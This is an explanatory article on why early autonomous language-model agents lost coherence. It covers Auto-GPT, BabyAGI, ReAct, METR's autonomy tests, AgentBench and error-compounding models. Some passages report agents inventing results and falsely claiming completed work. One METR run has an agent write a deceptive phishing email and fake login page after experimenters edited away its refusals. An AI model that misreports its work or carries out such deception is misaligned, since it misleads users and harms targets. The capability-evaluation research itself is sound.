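# Reasoning breakdown in early autonomous language-model agents and what it says about their usefulness

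## Early autonomous agents and why coherence mattered

An autonomous language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a goal and lets the model choose actions towards it, one after another, without a person checking each one. A language model by itself only writes a continuation of the text it is given (the prompt), so the agent also needs software called a scaffold, which carries out the actions the model writes down, stores the history of the run and assembles the next prompt. Such agents became widely known in the spring of 2023, when two free programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of OpenAI's release of its GPT-4 model. Both could turn a one-line goal into a sensible plan, but they tended to lose track of the plan as they carried it out.

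A person using a chatbot reads each answer and asks again if it has gone wrong, but much of an agent's next input is its own earlier output, which nobody reads between steps. A reviewer for the technology site Tom's Hardware tried both programs in April 2023 and found that they made the ordinary mistakes of their underlying models, then amplified them by continuing down the wrong path. Experiences like this suggest that a model that reasons well for the length of one answer is useful as an agent only for as long as it stays coherent, meaning that it keeps its actions consistent with the goal, the plan and what has already happened.

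The claim is open to dispute. An agent may fail because it lacks a skill the task requires, and following the plan more consistently would not help. It may also produce something useful before it loses track of the plan. However, the blogger thezvi noted in *On AutoGPT* that the favourable reports mostly concerned things GPT-4 could do without the loop.

### The agent loop

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, set out the loop in a form that many agents of the time shared. They worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a user wants a recipe for lentil soup, saved in a file named soup.txt. The run begins like this:

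1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that contains the goal and the kinds of action available, for example searching the web, opening a page or writing a file.
2. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning: there is no recipe yet, so a search has to come before anything else.
3. The model writes its chosen action in a format that the scaffold can read, here a search for "lentil soup recipe".
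4. The scaffold runs the search and collects the result, a page of links.
5. The scaffold adds the reasoning, the action and the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole lengthened text back to the model.

One pass through this cycle is a step. In the next steps, the model might open one of the links, write the ingredients and method to soup.txt, and declare the task complete. The full record of reasoning, actions and results is the run's trajectory. A run normally ends when the model itself declares that it has finished.

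The model retains nothing from one step to the next, so it can take account of the file name, or the fact that the file already exists, only if the prompt contains that information. The prompt also has a maximum length, called the context window. When the history outgrew it, the simplest of the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built dropped the earliest actions from the prompt. That agent also saved long results to a file instead of showing them in full. A task as short as the soup recipe never comes near the limit, but in a run of several hundred steps, the agent may search again for something it found an hour earlier because the record of finding it is no longer in the prompt.

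### Chain of thought and ReAct

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied the kind of written reasoning in the second item of that list in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used the term chain of thought for a series of intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final answer. One of their examples concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt included an example with only an answer, the model replied 27. When the example also showed its working, the model wrote that 23 minus 20 is 3 and 3 plus 6 is 9, the correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, including eight worked examples in the prompt more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models.

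Two control experiments help explain the gain. In the first, Wei and colleagues had the model answer after printing a row of dots as long as the equation the problem required, so that it spent extra computation without writing any reasoning. In the second, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both performed about as well as no reasoning at all, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate text and needs it before the answer. The gain appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains.

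Even good models could produce incoherent reasoning within a single answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that led to wrong answers. About 46 per cent were nearly right, with an arithmetic error or a missing step, and the other 54 per cent contained major errors of understanding or coherence.

Chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't check facts against the outside world, so a false fact in one step passes unchecked into the next. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined written reasoning with action. At time $t$, an agent chooses its next action based on its context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the sequence of observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far. ReAct expands the set of possible actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of all language. An action from $L$, called a "thought", doesn't change the environment or produce an observation.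 It only extends the context, which becomes $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, where $\hat{a}_t$ is the thought. The agent's plan is therefore text in the context that it can consult and revise in later steps. The paper compares this to a cook who tells himself that everything is cut, so he should heat the water, or that he is out of salt, so he will use soy sauce instead.

"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" tested its method on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does chores in a simulated household that can take more than 50 steps. On 134 games held back for testing, the best of six ReAct prompts succeeded 71 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the best prompt with actions alone. The six ReAct prompts averaged 57 per cent, which gives a fairer idea of what a user could expect. Without written thoughts, the model often lost track of the state of the game.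 In one run it kept acting as if a sink held a pepper shaker that was not there.

ReAct also sometimes got stuck in loops, a fault documented months before Auto-GPT existed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, it scored slightly below plain chain of thought (27.4 against 29.4 per cent). Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 per cent of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct, but reasoning errors rose from 16 to 47 per cent. In these errors, the model often repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and did not get out of the loop. Yao and colleagues suspected their decoding method, which always chose the most likely next word.

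*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the original explanation of why ReAct helped. It attributes performance in ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to the interleaving of thought with action or the particular content of the thoughts. Changes as small as a synonym in the examples could disrupt the results. Yao and colleagues had used the same example trajectories with and without thoughts, so this resemblance is unlikely to explain the whole gap they found. Still, the later result makes a well-written thought weaker evidence that the agent is following a plan, since the model may be copying the form of the examples.

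### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

In 2023 two people outside the large AI laboratories put these ideas into programs that anyone with an OpenAI account could run. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traced the programs' origins. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of Significant Gravitas, uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, released BabyAGI in early April after setting out to automate the founding of a company.

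The project page of Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* describes a program that chains together a model's "thoughts" to reach whatever goal the user sets, with internet access, file storage, and short-term and long-term memory. The user gave the agent a name, a role and a list of goals. According to Tom's Hardware, the screen showed passages labelled Thoughts, Reasoning, Plan and Criticism at every step. By default the program asked for approval before each step, but the user could approve the next hundred steps at once and let it run on its own.

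BabyAGI kept its plan in an explicit task list, outside the model. The program took the first task from the list, had the model complete it and stored the result. It then had the model propose new tasks based on that result, had it prioritize the whole list, and started over. Developers at LangChain, an open-source library for linking prompts together, rebuilt the program. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* reproduces the prompt for carrying out a task, which contains the overall objective, the tasks already completed and the current task.

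On paper, this design solves the problem of the overflowing prompt, since the objective reappears every time and the list survives however long the run lasts. But the model could rewrite the list after every task, so the plan was only as stable as the latest rewrite. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* said that Auto-GPT planned one step at a time while BabyAGI planned a sequence and then acted on it, but that describes only the start of a BabyAGI run. Nakajima seems to have recognized the instability, because E2B, a company with a directory of agents, lists a later version of his in which the model creates the task list once and the program then works through it.

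The other addition was external memory. Both programs could use Pinecone, a vector database, which represents each stored text as a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. A query returns the stored texts nearest to it. In a survey of agent designs, Weng (2023) compared the context window to short-term memory and a vector database to long-term memory with practically unlimited capacity. However, the agent can use only what the search retrieves. A note that soup.txt already exists may not closely resemble the task "choose a recipe", and if the search misses the note, the agent has no other way to know that the file exists. External memory was not a settled part of the design either. In June 2023, Shorten and Hwang (2023) added a notice to *Giving Auto-GPT Long-Term Memory with Weaviate* that Auto-GPT had temporarily dropped support for external vector databases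 while its developers reworked the code.

### Planning and execution

Kahn points out that Nakajima's original BabyAGI took no actions and its "results" were just more text. LangChain's documentation page *BabyAGI* shows that, without tools, the program makes a good list of tasks but produces nothing concrete when executing them.

Planning means describing a series of actions that would reach the goal, while execution means taking those actions in an environment and changing the plan when the results are unexpected. A model can write a plan in a single reply, drawing on the many plans in its training text, and it gets no feedback while it writes. Execution takes a reply for each step, and each reply depends on what the earlier ones did. A convincing plan is therefore weak evidence that an agent can follow it. Kinniment and colleagues saw this difference in GPT-4 and Claude, which wrote plausible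 plans but did not carry them through once difficulties came up.

### Four meanings of "breakdown"

People may mean different things when they say that an agent broke down. The mildest failure is a single wrong step, such as the soup agent opening a page that sells soup bowls. The error is visible on the page, and the agent can correct it in the next step. A lost goal is harder to spot because each action still looks reasonable even though the series no longer serves the request, as when the agent starts comparing saucepans. Something similar happened when the reviewer at Tom's Hardware asked BabyAGI for five tutorials. After the first one, it rewrote the list and began again.

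An agent in a loop repeats an action, or a short cycle of actions, and gets the same result each time. An agent makes a false report of completion when, for example, it says it has saved a file that doesn't exist. Auto-GPT told the same reviewer that it had revised a tutorial in response to feedback from users, though it had no way to reach any. Loops waste money but are easy to see, while a false report can pass for success until somebody looks for the file.

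The literature has no agreed definition that covers these cases. Kinniment and colleagues ended a run when there were signs that the agent would not complete the task, such as a repetitive loop, and a person then graded the outcome. Reflexion, a 2023 method that Weng describes, stops a run for either of two reasons. It classes the run as inefficient if it goes on too long without success, and as a "hallucination" if the agent repeats the same action several times in a row and observes the same thing each time. Yao and colleagues class such repetition as a reasoning error and reserve "hallucination" for invented facts or reasoning. An agent that searches for soup five times and gets the same links would count as hallucinating in one study and as reasoning badly in the other, so their figures for either fault are not comparable.

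A breakdown can be defined by its outcome, as the point after which a run makes no further progress unless someone outside corrects it. Under this definition, a wrong step that the agent repairs is not a breakdown. A loop counts only if the agent never leaves it, and a lost goal counts only if the agent never returns to the task, however busy it stays. A false report counts because it ends the run with the work undone. However, an observer can apply this definition only in hindsight. If the scaffold stops a looping agent at step 50, nobody knows whether it would have recovered at step 60.

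### Coherence, capability and trustworthiness

An agent needs the capability to do things such as phrase a search, read a page or write a working script, and the coherence to do them in an order that still serves the goal after many steps. A failed run does not by itself show which was missing, and sometimes the fault lies in the scaffold. In one of the METR runs, a person had to step in because the browsing tool had a bug.

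Trustworthiness is also a separate matter. An agent is trustworthy if it is reasonable to let it take actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as making a payment or deleting data. A fully coherent agent can still misread an instruction at the start and act on that misreading to the end. Kahn warned in 2023 that agents might buy things or make appointments their users had not intended, and he quoted the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who found it easy to imagine situations where such systems "would be difficult to control".

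The early experiments gave little evidence about this, because their designers had sensibly made mistakes harmless. Yao and colleagues also tested ReAct on WebShop, a simulated online store where no purchase is real. ReAct chose a product that met every requirement in 40 per cent of runs, compared with 59.6 per cent for human experts. If the purchases had been real, it would have spent money on the wrong item in some of the other runs.

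## How the agents of 2023 failed

### What users found

In April 2023, Auto-GPT ranked first on GitHub, and the blogger thezvi looked for things it had accomplished. He first answered "Nothing, absolutely nothing", but immediately added that some people had found it quicker than a chatbot for market research. Otherwise, he saw the agent get distracted or confused, get caught in loops and leave work half-finished. He expected developers to improve it quickly, thought the loops would be easy to fix, and considered the program harmless for now.

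Even a session that went comparatively well produced poor work. The reviewer at Tom's Hardware asked Auto-GPT for a three-page website for an invented web design company, including a privacy policy stating that the company collects no user data. The agent produced three pages after about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, but the privacy policy listed personal information the company might collect. On the home page, the agent praised a team of experienced developers it had invented. It also planned to upload the pages to a web server, although it had no login for one, and in its next thought it referred to its successes with file transfer.

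The reviewer said each request to OpenAI's servers cost a fraction of a penny, so a short experiment cost little. BabyAGI was a greater financial risk because it did not ask for approval between steps. The reviewer thought it would probably have run until the account was empty if nobody had stopped it.

Reports like these depend on who tried the program and what they asked for. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) instead tested Auto-GPT on a fixed set of 466 questions. One of the easier questions asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. A person needed eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer. Level 1 questions generally take up to five steps, Level 2 questions take between five and ten, and Level 3 questions can take any number. The team included a member from AutoGPT, so the test is unlikely to have been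 hostile to the program.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per question (Levels 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 and 0.15 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 and 11.7 |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 and 0.53 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 and 10.5 |

On Level 2 of GAIA, Auto-GPT's score amounts to one correct answer out of 245. GPT-4 did better with no tools, and better still when a person chose its plugins (add-ons for browsing the web or running code). Auto-GPT also took about as long as a human. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the poor results came from the prompt and settings Auto-GPT used to call GPT-4, and they wanted a new test. They also described its Level 1 result as disappointing compared with GPT-4 without tools, but their own figures do not support this. Because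 GAIA grades only the final answer, the scores do not show whether Auto-GPT looped, gave up or answered wrongly.

Later agents did far better on GAIA. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a top score of 64.8 per cent on the benchmark's 165 public questions, achieved by an agent built on Claude Opus 4. That evaluation cost $666, while an agent built on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2 per cent for $122.

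### METR's twelve tasks

The METR study by Kinniment and colleagues is the fullest account of how agents of this generation failed, because they read the trajectories as well as grading the results. They built four agents meant to perform about as well as publicly available ones. GPT-4-simple could only write out its reasoning and run commands on a computer. GPT-4-delegate could also browse the web and hand part of a task to a sub-agent, a new copy of the model with an empty history. The other two had similar abilities, but one used a pre-release version of GPT-4 and the other Claude 1.3.

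Each agent attempted each of 12 tasks once, for a total of 48 runs. METR wanted to know how close such agents were to surviving and copying themselves without human help, so the tasks covered skills they would need. The easiest task was finding a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was retraining an open language model to handle longer texts. Each task had its own written criteria for complete and partial success.

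Of the 48 runs, nine were rated "complete", three "partially complete" and 36 "not complete". All four agents completed the password search. Two made a phone call through the online telephone service Twilio, two found an Austrian vote count on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

### Kinds of failure

Kinniment and colleagues report that repetitive loops ended more than half of one agent's uncompleted tasks. They do not name the agent, but their descriptions of the runs fit GPT-4-delegate, which looped or kept repeating a failing command in six of its eight uncompleted tasks. In one, it created a Bitcoin wallet and then got stuck trying to work out how to access the wallet's credentials. GPT-4-delegate was also the most successful of the four agents, completing four tasks. A high share of loops doesn't necessarily mean an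 agent is weak, because an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to loop.

The agents also invented results. When asked to find two people who had recently joined a company, the Claude agent browsed the company's website and reported two names and email addresses that were not on the page.

Some plans were unrealistic from the start. One task was to count the dogs in a picture, and METR expected a successful agent to find an existing image-recognition tool or ask a person. The pre-release GPT-4 agent decided to train a recognition model itself, then made up a dataset and the access keys it needed. More often, the initial plan was sensible but generic, with little detail on the difficult parts.

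Agents often misdiagnosed errors too. The Claude agent wrote a script to make the phone call, and when the script failed, it concluded that its Twilio credentials were invalid. Two other agents completed the same task, so the fault was probably in the script rather than the credentials. A wrong diagnosis like this can end a run by itself, because the agent stops looking for the real cause.

The GPT-4 agents also delegated poorly. Their prompt told them that a sub-agent would not see the earlier history and that they should pass on critical information, but their messages frequently left out things like account credentials. Kinniment and colleagues attribute this to the agents' poor understanding of their own situation, and they give a more drastic example from the Claude agent. Its task was to make sure that its scaffold would restart after a crash. To test its solution, it issued a command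 to shut the scaffold down without having checked where the program was or how to start it. This would have ended the agent's own run if the real scaffold had not been running on a different machine.

These categories overlap, and the study does not count how often each occurred. The agents also recovered from some mistakes, especially when an error message explained what had gone wrong. Later systems had similar weaknesses. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) tested three open-source agent frameworks on 34 programming tasks and found that they completed about half. Poor planning and inadequate refinement between attempts were among the causes of failure.

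### A run of more than a hundred actions

One run shows how several of these faults can follow from each other. GPT-4-delegate had to obtain a student's university login with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, and the experimenters were to intercept any messages the agent sent. The run took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen subtasks.

The agent began by delegating research on the student, but it left the university out of its instructions, and the research covered a different person with the same name. The agent then drafted an email that named the right university but appealed to the wrong person's interests. Next it built an imitation login page, which was too unconvincing for the run to count as more than a partial success. It tried to find a company to host the page and signed up with a placeholder address, although it had a working email account.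 A security check stopped it at the first company. On the second company's site, it repeatedly clicked the wrong element, and the run ended.

This run went wrong in the first delegation, though a summary might give "loop" as the cause of failure. Most later steps followed reasonably from the ones before, and nothing in the results alerted the agent to its mistake. A search for a common name can return plausible results about the wrong person, without the error message that a mistyped command would produce.

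The experimenters gave the agent almost no help. It refused to continue ten times, in about 6 per cent of its actions. METR wanted to measure what the agent could do, not what it was willing to do, so the experimenters edited each refusal to let the run continue but added no hints about the task.

### Limits of the METR study

Kinniment and colleagues ran all models at temperature 0, at which a model always picks the most likely next word. Yao and colleagues had suspected that this setting made ReAct repeat itself. The setting makes runs easier to reproduce, but it may also encourage loops. If a failed action leaves the agent in nearly the same situation, the most likely next action may be the one that just failed. Repetition is not inevitable, because the growing history changes the prompt a little each time. METR's researchers thought that small changes in temperature, fine-tuning (further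 training of a finished model) or scaffolding might affect the loops, and they did not expect larger models to reduce them predictably.

The scaffolds may also have contributed. The browser used by the two delegating GPT-4 agents gave the model a list of its past commands but only the current page. The Claude agent's browser kept earlier pages in the prompt, so the model could detect, for example, that scrolling down had changed nothing. All four runs that ended in a browsing loop were by the two GPT-4 agents. There were few runs and the agents used different models, so this only hints that the missing pages caused some of the loops.

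Fine-tuning also mattered. GPT-4-delegate, which used the release version of GPT-4, completed four tasks, while the pre-release version completed one in almost the same scaffold. OpenAI had fine-tuned the release version to be more helpful and harmless, but not specifically for tasks like these. The release version also had a longer context window, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

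The results could also overstate the agents' abilities, because METR had developed its scaffolds on some of the tasks it later used for testing and had tuned its browser on the BBC task in particular. Kinniment and colleagues thought a large overestimate unlikely, because they had avoided most task-specific changes and saw similar behaviour on new tasks.

The study's trajectories show how agents failed but provide little evidence of their success rates. With one attempt per task, an agent that succeeds half the time has an even chance of failing, and would then look the same as one that always fails. The overall success rate of nine in 48 also depends on the choice of tasks. Without the password search, it would be five in 44.

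### Running out of turns and wrong answers

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, had enough runs to count different endings. They tested 27 models in eight environments, including a command line, a database, a web shop and the household game ALFWorld. They sorted the runs into five groups:

- The history exceeded the model's context window.
- The model replied in the wrong format.
- The model chose an action that the environment did not allow.
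- The model used up its turns or kept repeating itself.
- The run ended normally, whether or not the result was correct.

Commercial models ended 61.5 per cent of their runs normally and reached the turn limit or repeated themselves in 24.9 per cent. For open models, the figures were 39.1 and 36.9 per cent. Liu and colleagues say runs went unfinished mainly because models reached the turn limit, which they attribute to weak reasoning and decision-making over many turns.

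A run that ends normally can still fail. On the command line, 75 per cent of runs ended normally and 24 per cent reached the turn limit, but the average success rate was only 10.8 per cent. So about 64 per cent of runs ended normally with a wrong result, more than twice the share that ran out of turns. In a puzzle game where the model questions a host to reconstruct a story, 82.5 per cent of runs reached the limit, but a player who can't solve such a puzzle keeps asking until the turns run out. In the household game, most runs ended because the model chose an invalid action.

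These averages include many small open models and do not describe GPT-4 well. GPT-4 succeeded in 42.4 per cent of the command-line tasks and 78 per cent of the household tasks. AgentBench also does not give a separate rate for loops, because it counts runs that looped until they ran out of turns together with runs that were still making slow progress.

Individual runs show more clearly when an agent recovers. In one, Claude 2 left out the punctuation that a database query required around a column name containing spaces. The database returned an error that quoted the text near the mistake, and the model corrected it. The next error pointed to the same problem in the table's name, and the model corrected that too.

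GPT-3.5 Turbo received less informative feedback in the household game. It had to find a bar of soap, clean it and put it on the countertop. It opened the first cabinet, found only a cloth, and planned to search the second. It then tried to examine the second cabinet without going there first, and the game replied that the first cabinet was closed. The model opened the first cabinet again and repeated the cycle several times. Its written plan to search elsewhere was right every time, but it never moved to the second cabinet before trying to examine it.

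GPT-4 played the same game and went to each cabinet in turn. After searching most of the room, it wrote that there was no soap and the task had failed. The game only returned a message that nothing had happened, so GPT-4 kept looking and found the soap on the countertop. Liu and colleagues credit the model with the ability to reflect on its own mistakes, but the game's rules also helped by not letting it quit. METR ended a run when an agent gave up, so it would have counted this attempt as a failure.

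## How error rates per step limit task length

An agent can get almost every step right and still fail most of its long tasks. Let $p$ be the agent's step accuracy, the probability that it gets any one step right. Suppose that $p$ is the same at every step, that errors are independent (one error makes another neither more nor less likely) and that the agent never recovers from an error. It then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99 per cent step accuracy, it completes a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time.

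Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around to find the horizon length $H_s$, the number of steps a model completes without error at a chosen success rate $s$. Setting $p^n = s$ and taking logarithms gives $n \ln p = \ln s$, so

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
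|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, $\ln p$ is close to minus the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can take about ten times as many steps. At any given error rate, an agent that must succeed 99 per cent of the time can take only a sixty-ninth as many steps as one that must succeed half the time.

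### LeCun's argument and the reply

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was then also chief AI scientist at Meta, used this arithmetic against language models in March 2023 at *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, a debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. He was criticising autoregressive models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On slides for a lecture that July, LeCun (2023) let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. He concluded that such models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. His Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) still included the slide, and PPC Land's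 *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025.

How bad this is depends on $e$, but the slides give no value for it. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that an error rate of 1 per cent per token would halve the chance of a correct answer about every 70 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Chatbots often write correct answers much longer than that, so either their error rate per token is far below 1 per cent or a bad token does not always ruin the answer.

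Sinha and colleagues accept the formula but draw the opposite lesson from it. Each time the number of steps a model completes half the time doubles, the next doubling requires a smaller gain in step accuracy. Going from 8 steps to 16 requires raising step accuracy from 91.7 to 95.8 per cent, or about four percentage points. Going from 64 to 128 requires only half a point, from 98.9 to 99.5 per cent. Progress on a test of single steps would therefore appear to slow almost to a halt while the length of task the model could complete kept doubling.

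Both readings follow from the formula. A model with a fixed error rate will almost certainly fail if the task is long enough, but it can probably complete a task of any given length if its error rate is low enough. The disagreement is about how far developers can reduce errors, which the formula doesn't show. Doubling the task length at the same chance of success requires roughly halving the error rate, and half a percentage point of accuracy may be much harder to gain at 99 per cent than at 90. In practice, it matters less that the chance of success eventually approaches zero than whether it does so within the length of the tasks people want done.

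### Ord's half-life

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents, since one agent may take 20 small steps where another takes five large ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured the length of a task by the time a person would need to do it. He assumed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of such work, if it has not failed yet, is always the same. If the hazard rate is $\lambda$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

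$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50} = \ln 2 / \lambda$ is the length of task the agent completes half the time. This is the formula for radioactive decay, so Ord called $T_{50}$ the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has one chance in four of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. More generally, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

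Ord checked the idea against METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. METR had drawn a curve of success against task length for each agent, using a formula with two adjustable numbers. Ord added an exponential curve, which has only one, to the charts for six agents. It fitted some agents better than METR's curve and others worse, and he judged the two about equally good overall. He preferred the exponential curve because it was simpler, but he had compared them by eye and said the hypothesis still needed a formal statistical test.

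Under the model, the time horizon at success rate $q$ should be $\ln q / \ln 0.5$ times the half-life, or 0.32 times for 80 per cent success and about 1/69 for 99 per cent. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 0.25 at 80 per cent, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The prediction for 99 per cent is much harder to check. If it holds, an agent with a half-life of one hour would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks that take a person 52 seconds or less. METR had found that the 50 per cent horizon doubled every seven months. At that pace, the 99 per cent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 per cent horizon did. Faster doubling would shorten the delay in proportion.

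People did not follow the same curve. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put them at about 6 per cent on 12-hour tasks, but they were above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also suggested that the chart may mix people of different ability, in which case weaker people would account for many of the failures on short tasks while stronger people kept the success rate up on long ones.

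He took the agents' constant hazard rate as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

### Clustered errors and recovery

Miranda lists the three assumptions behind the compounding argument: a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. Dropping independence alone can greatly change the result. Suppose that half of an agent's runs contain no errors, perhaps because the agent understood the task, and the other half have a 2 per cent chance of error at each step. The average error rate is 1 per cent, but about half the runs get through 500 steps without an error. If errors were independent at the same average rate, only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent, of runs would do so.

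For recovery, Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and a chance of moving between them at each step. Let $a$ be the chance that an agent on track leaves it and $r$ the chance that an agent off track returns. If $q_n$ is the probability of being on track after $n$ steps, then

$$q_{n+1} = (1-a)\,q_n + r\,(1-q_n).$$

An agent that starts on track has

$$q_n = \frac{r}{a+r} + \frac{a}{a+r}(1-a-r)^n.$$

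If $r$ is zero, this reduces to $(1-a)^n$, the original formula. If $a$ is 1 per cent and $r$ is 20 per cent, the second term soon becomes negligible and the agent is on track about 95 per cent of the time, however long the run. Over 500 steps it goes off track about five times and takes five steps on average to get back.

An agent often only needs to be on track at step 500, which is easier than making no errors in 500 steps. A person who asks for working software doesn't mind that the agent wrote a bug at step 40 and fixed it at step 45. But in this model, the agent can undo every error. Suppose instead that one error in ten is permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file. These errors accumulate and, in the long run, determine how far the agent gets. The chance of being on track after 500 steps falls from 95 to 59 per cent, and it drops below one half at about 680 steps.

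This modified model also weakens Ord's inference about recovery. The agent recovers from nine errors in ten, but its success rate still falls almost exactly exponentially with task length because permanent errors arrive at a nearly constant rate. An agent can therefore have a constant hazard rate and still recover well from ordinary mistakes.

Miranda's post presents the two-state model as a hypothesis to test and reports no results. The 20 per cent figure is illustrative, and the real one must depend heavily on feedback. In AgentBench, Claude 2 repaired a database query because the error message quoted the text near the mistake. The METR agent that researched the wrong student got no such feedback, and its chance of recovery was close to zero.

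Readers of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argued over whether language models could recover from their own mistakes. One considered LeCun plainly refuted, because a model that reasons in writing can produce a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. Another replied that a model learns to continue human text, so it has few examples of how to continue from mistakes that people don't make. This second reader thought grammar might never break down, because the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, but expected scientific papers to be harder, because their authors remove mistakes before publication.

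The second reader also played GPT-4 against a chess program. GPT-4 made legal moves until deep into the game, then lost track of the board and proposed three illegal moves. The prompt had included an instruction to check its move and choose another if the move was illegal. This was only one game, but it shows how a check can fail when the model relies on the same mistaken picture of the board that produced the error.

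### "How Fast Do Agents Rot?"

The remaining assumption is that the error rate stays constant during a run. Sinha and colleagues used this assumption in their formula but found in their experiments that it did not hold. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested it on nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. None of the nine was among the leading models when the paper appeared in September 2026.

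Three of the four tasks required the agent to track account balances, the value of a variable, or a short, repeatedly edited string of text through a series of instructions. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a chain by calling a tool at each link, and it could see the next link only after inspecting the current one. A program checked every answer. Mittal used 10,664 runs to compare whether success declined with task length along the geometric curve $p^n$, in a sudden drop or in a straight line. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

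The results on the hidden chain seem to fit a constant error rate per step less well. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four steps, 87 per cent of the time with eight and 13 per cent with 16. At a constant rate, doubling the steps from eight to 16 should have squared the success rate, giving 76 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67 to 27 per cent, when squaring would give 45. All the success rates on this task are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 runs. Chance could explain DeepSeek-V3's shortfall but could hardly explain Qwen's.

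The published figures are more uneven than Mittal's description, in which every model collapses from near-perfect performance on this task. The smallest model failed at every length, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did better with four steps than with two. Some of the failures also involved formatting errors. In 21 per cent of runs across the study, the model wrote at least one reply that the program could not read as an action, and this happened more often in longer runs.

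Mittal reports that average step accuracy fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long runs to 44 per cent in the last third, and presents this as direct evidence that the hazard rises. The evidence is weaker if the averages include runs that had already failed, because the hazard rate concerns only runs that have not. Mittal also found that agents rarely recovered from an error, so more runs have gone wrong by the last third. Including those runs would make average accuracy fall even if the hazard were constant.

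The study also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of text in the context. On the three tracking tasks, one version carried the current state forward and showed the agent only recent history. Success fell faster with added steps than in the ordinary version. When Mittal put all the instructions into a single prompt, success started lower but fell at about the same rate as in the ordinary version. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline and warns against cutting an agent's history to save money. The warning seems sound, but the shortened version also removed some of the agent's own earlier reasoning, so it does not isolate the effect of length.

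### Checking the projections

Mittal then uses the geometric law and what the paper calls the mean step reliability, 0.61, to project how often an agent would succeed on tasks as long as those in well-known benchmarks. The published projections do not match this formula. For eight steps, the paper gives 0.42, but $0.61^8$ is about 0.02. No single value of $p$ produces the whole series, since 0.42 at eight steps requires a constant accuracy of about 0.90 and the paper's 0.24 at 100 steps requires about 0.986.

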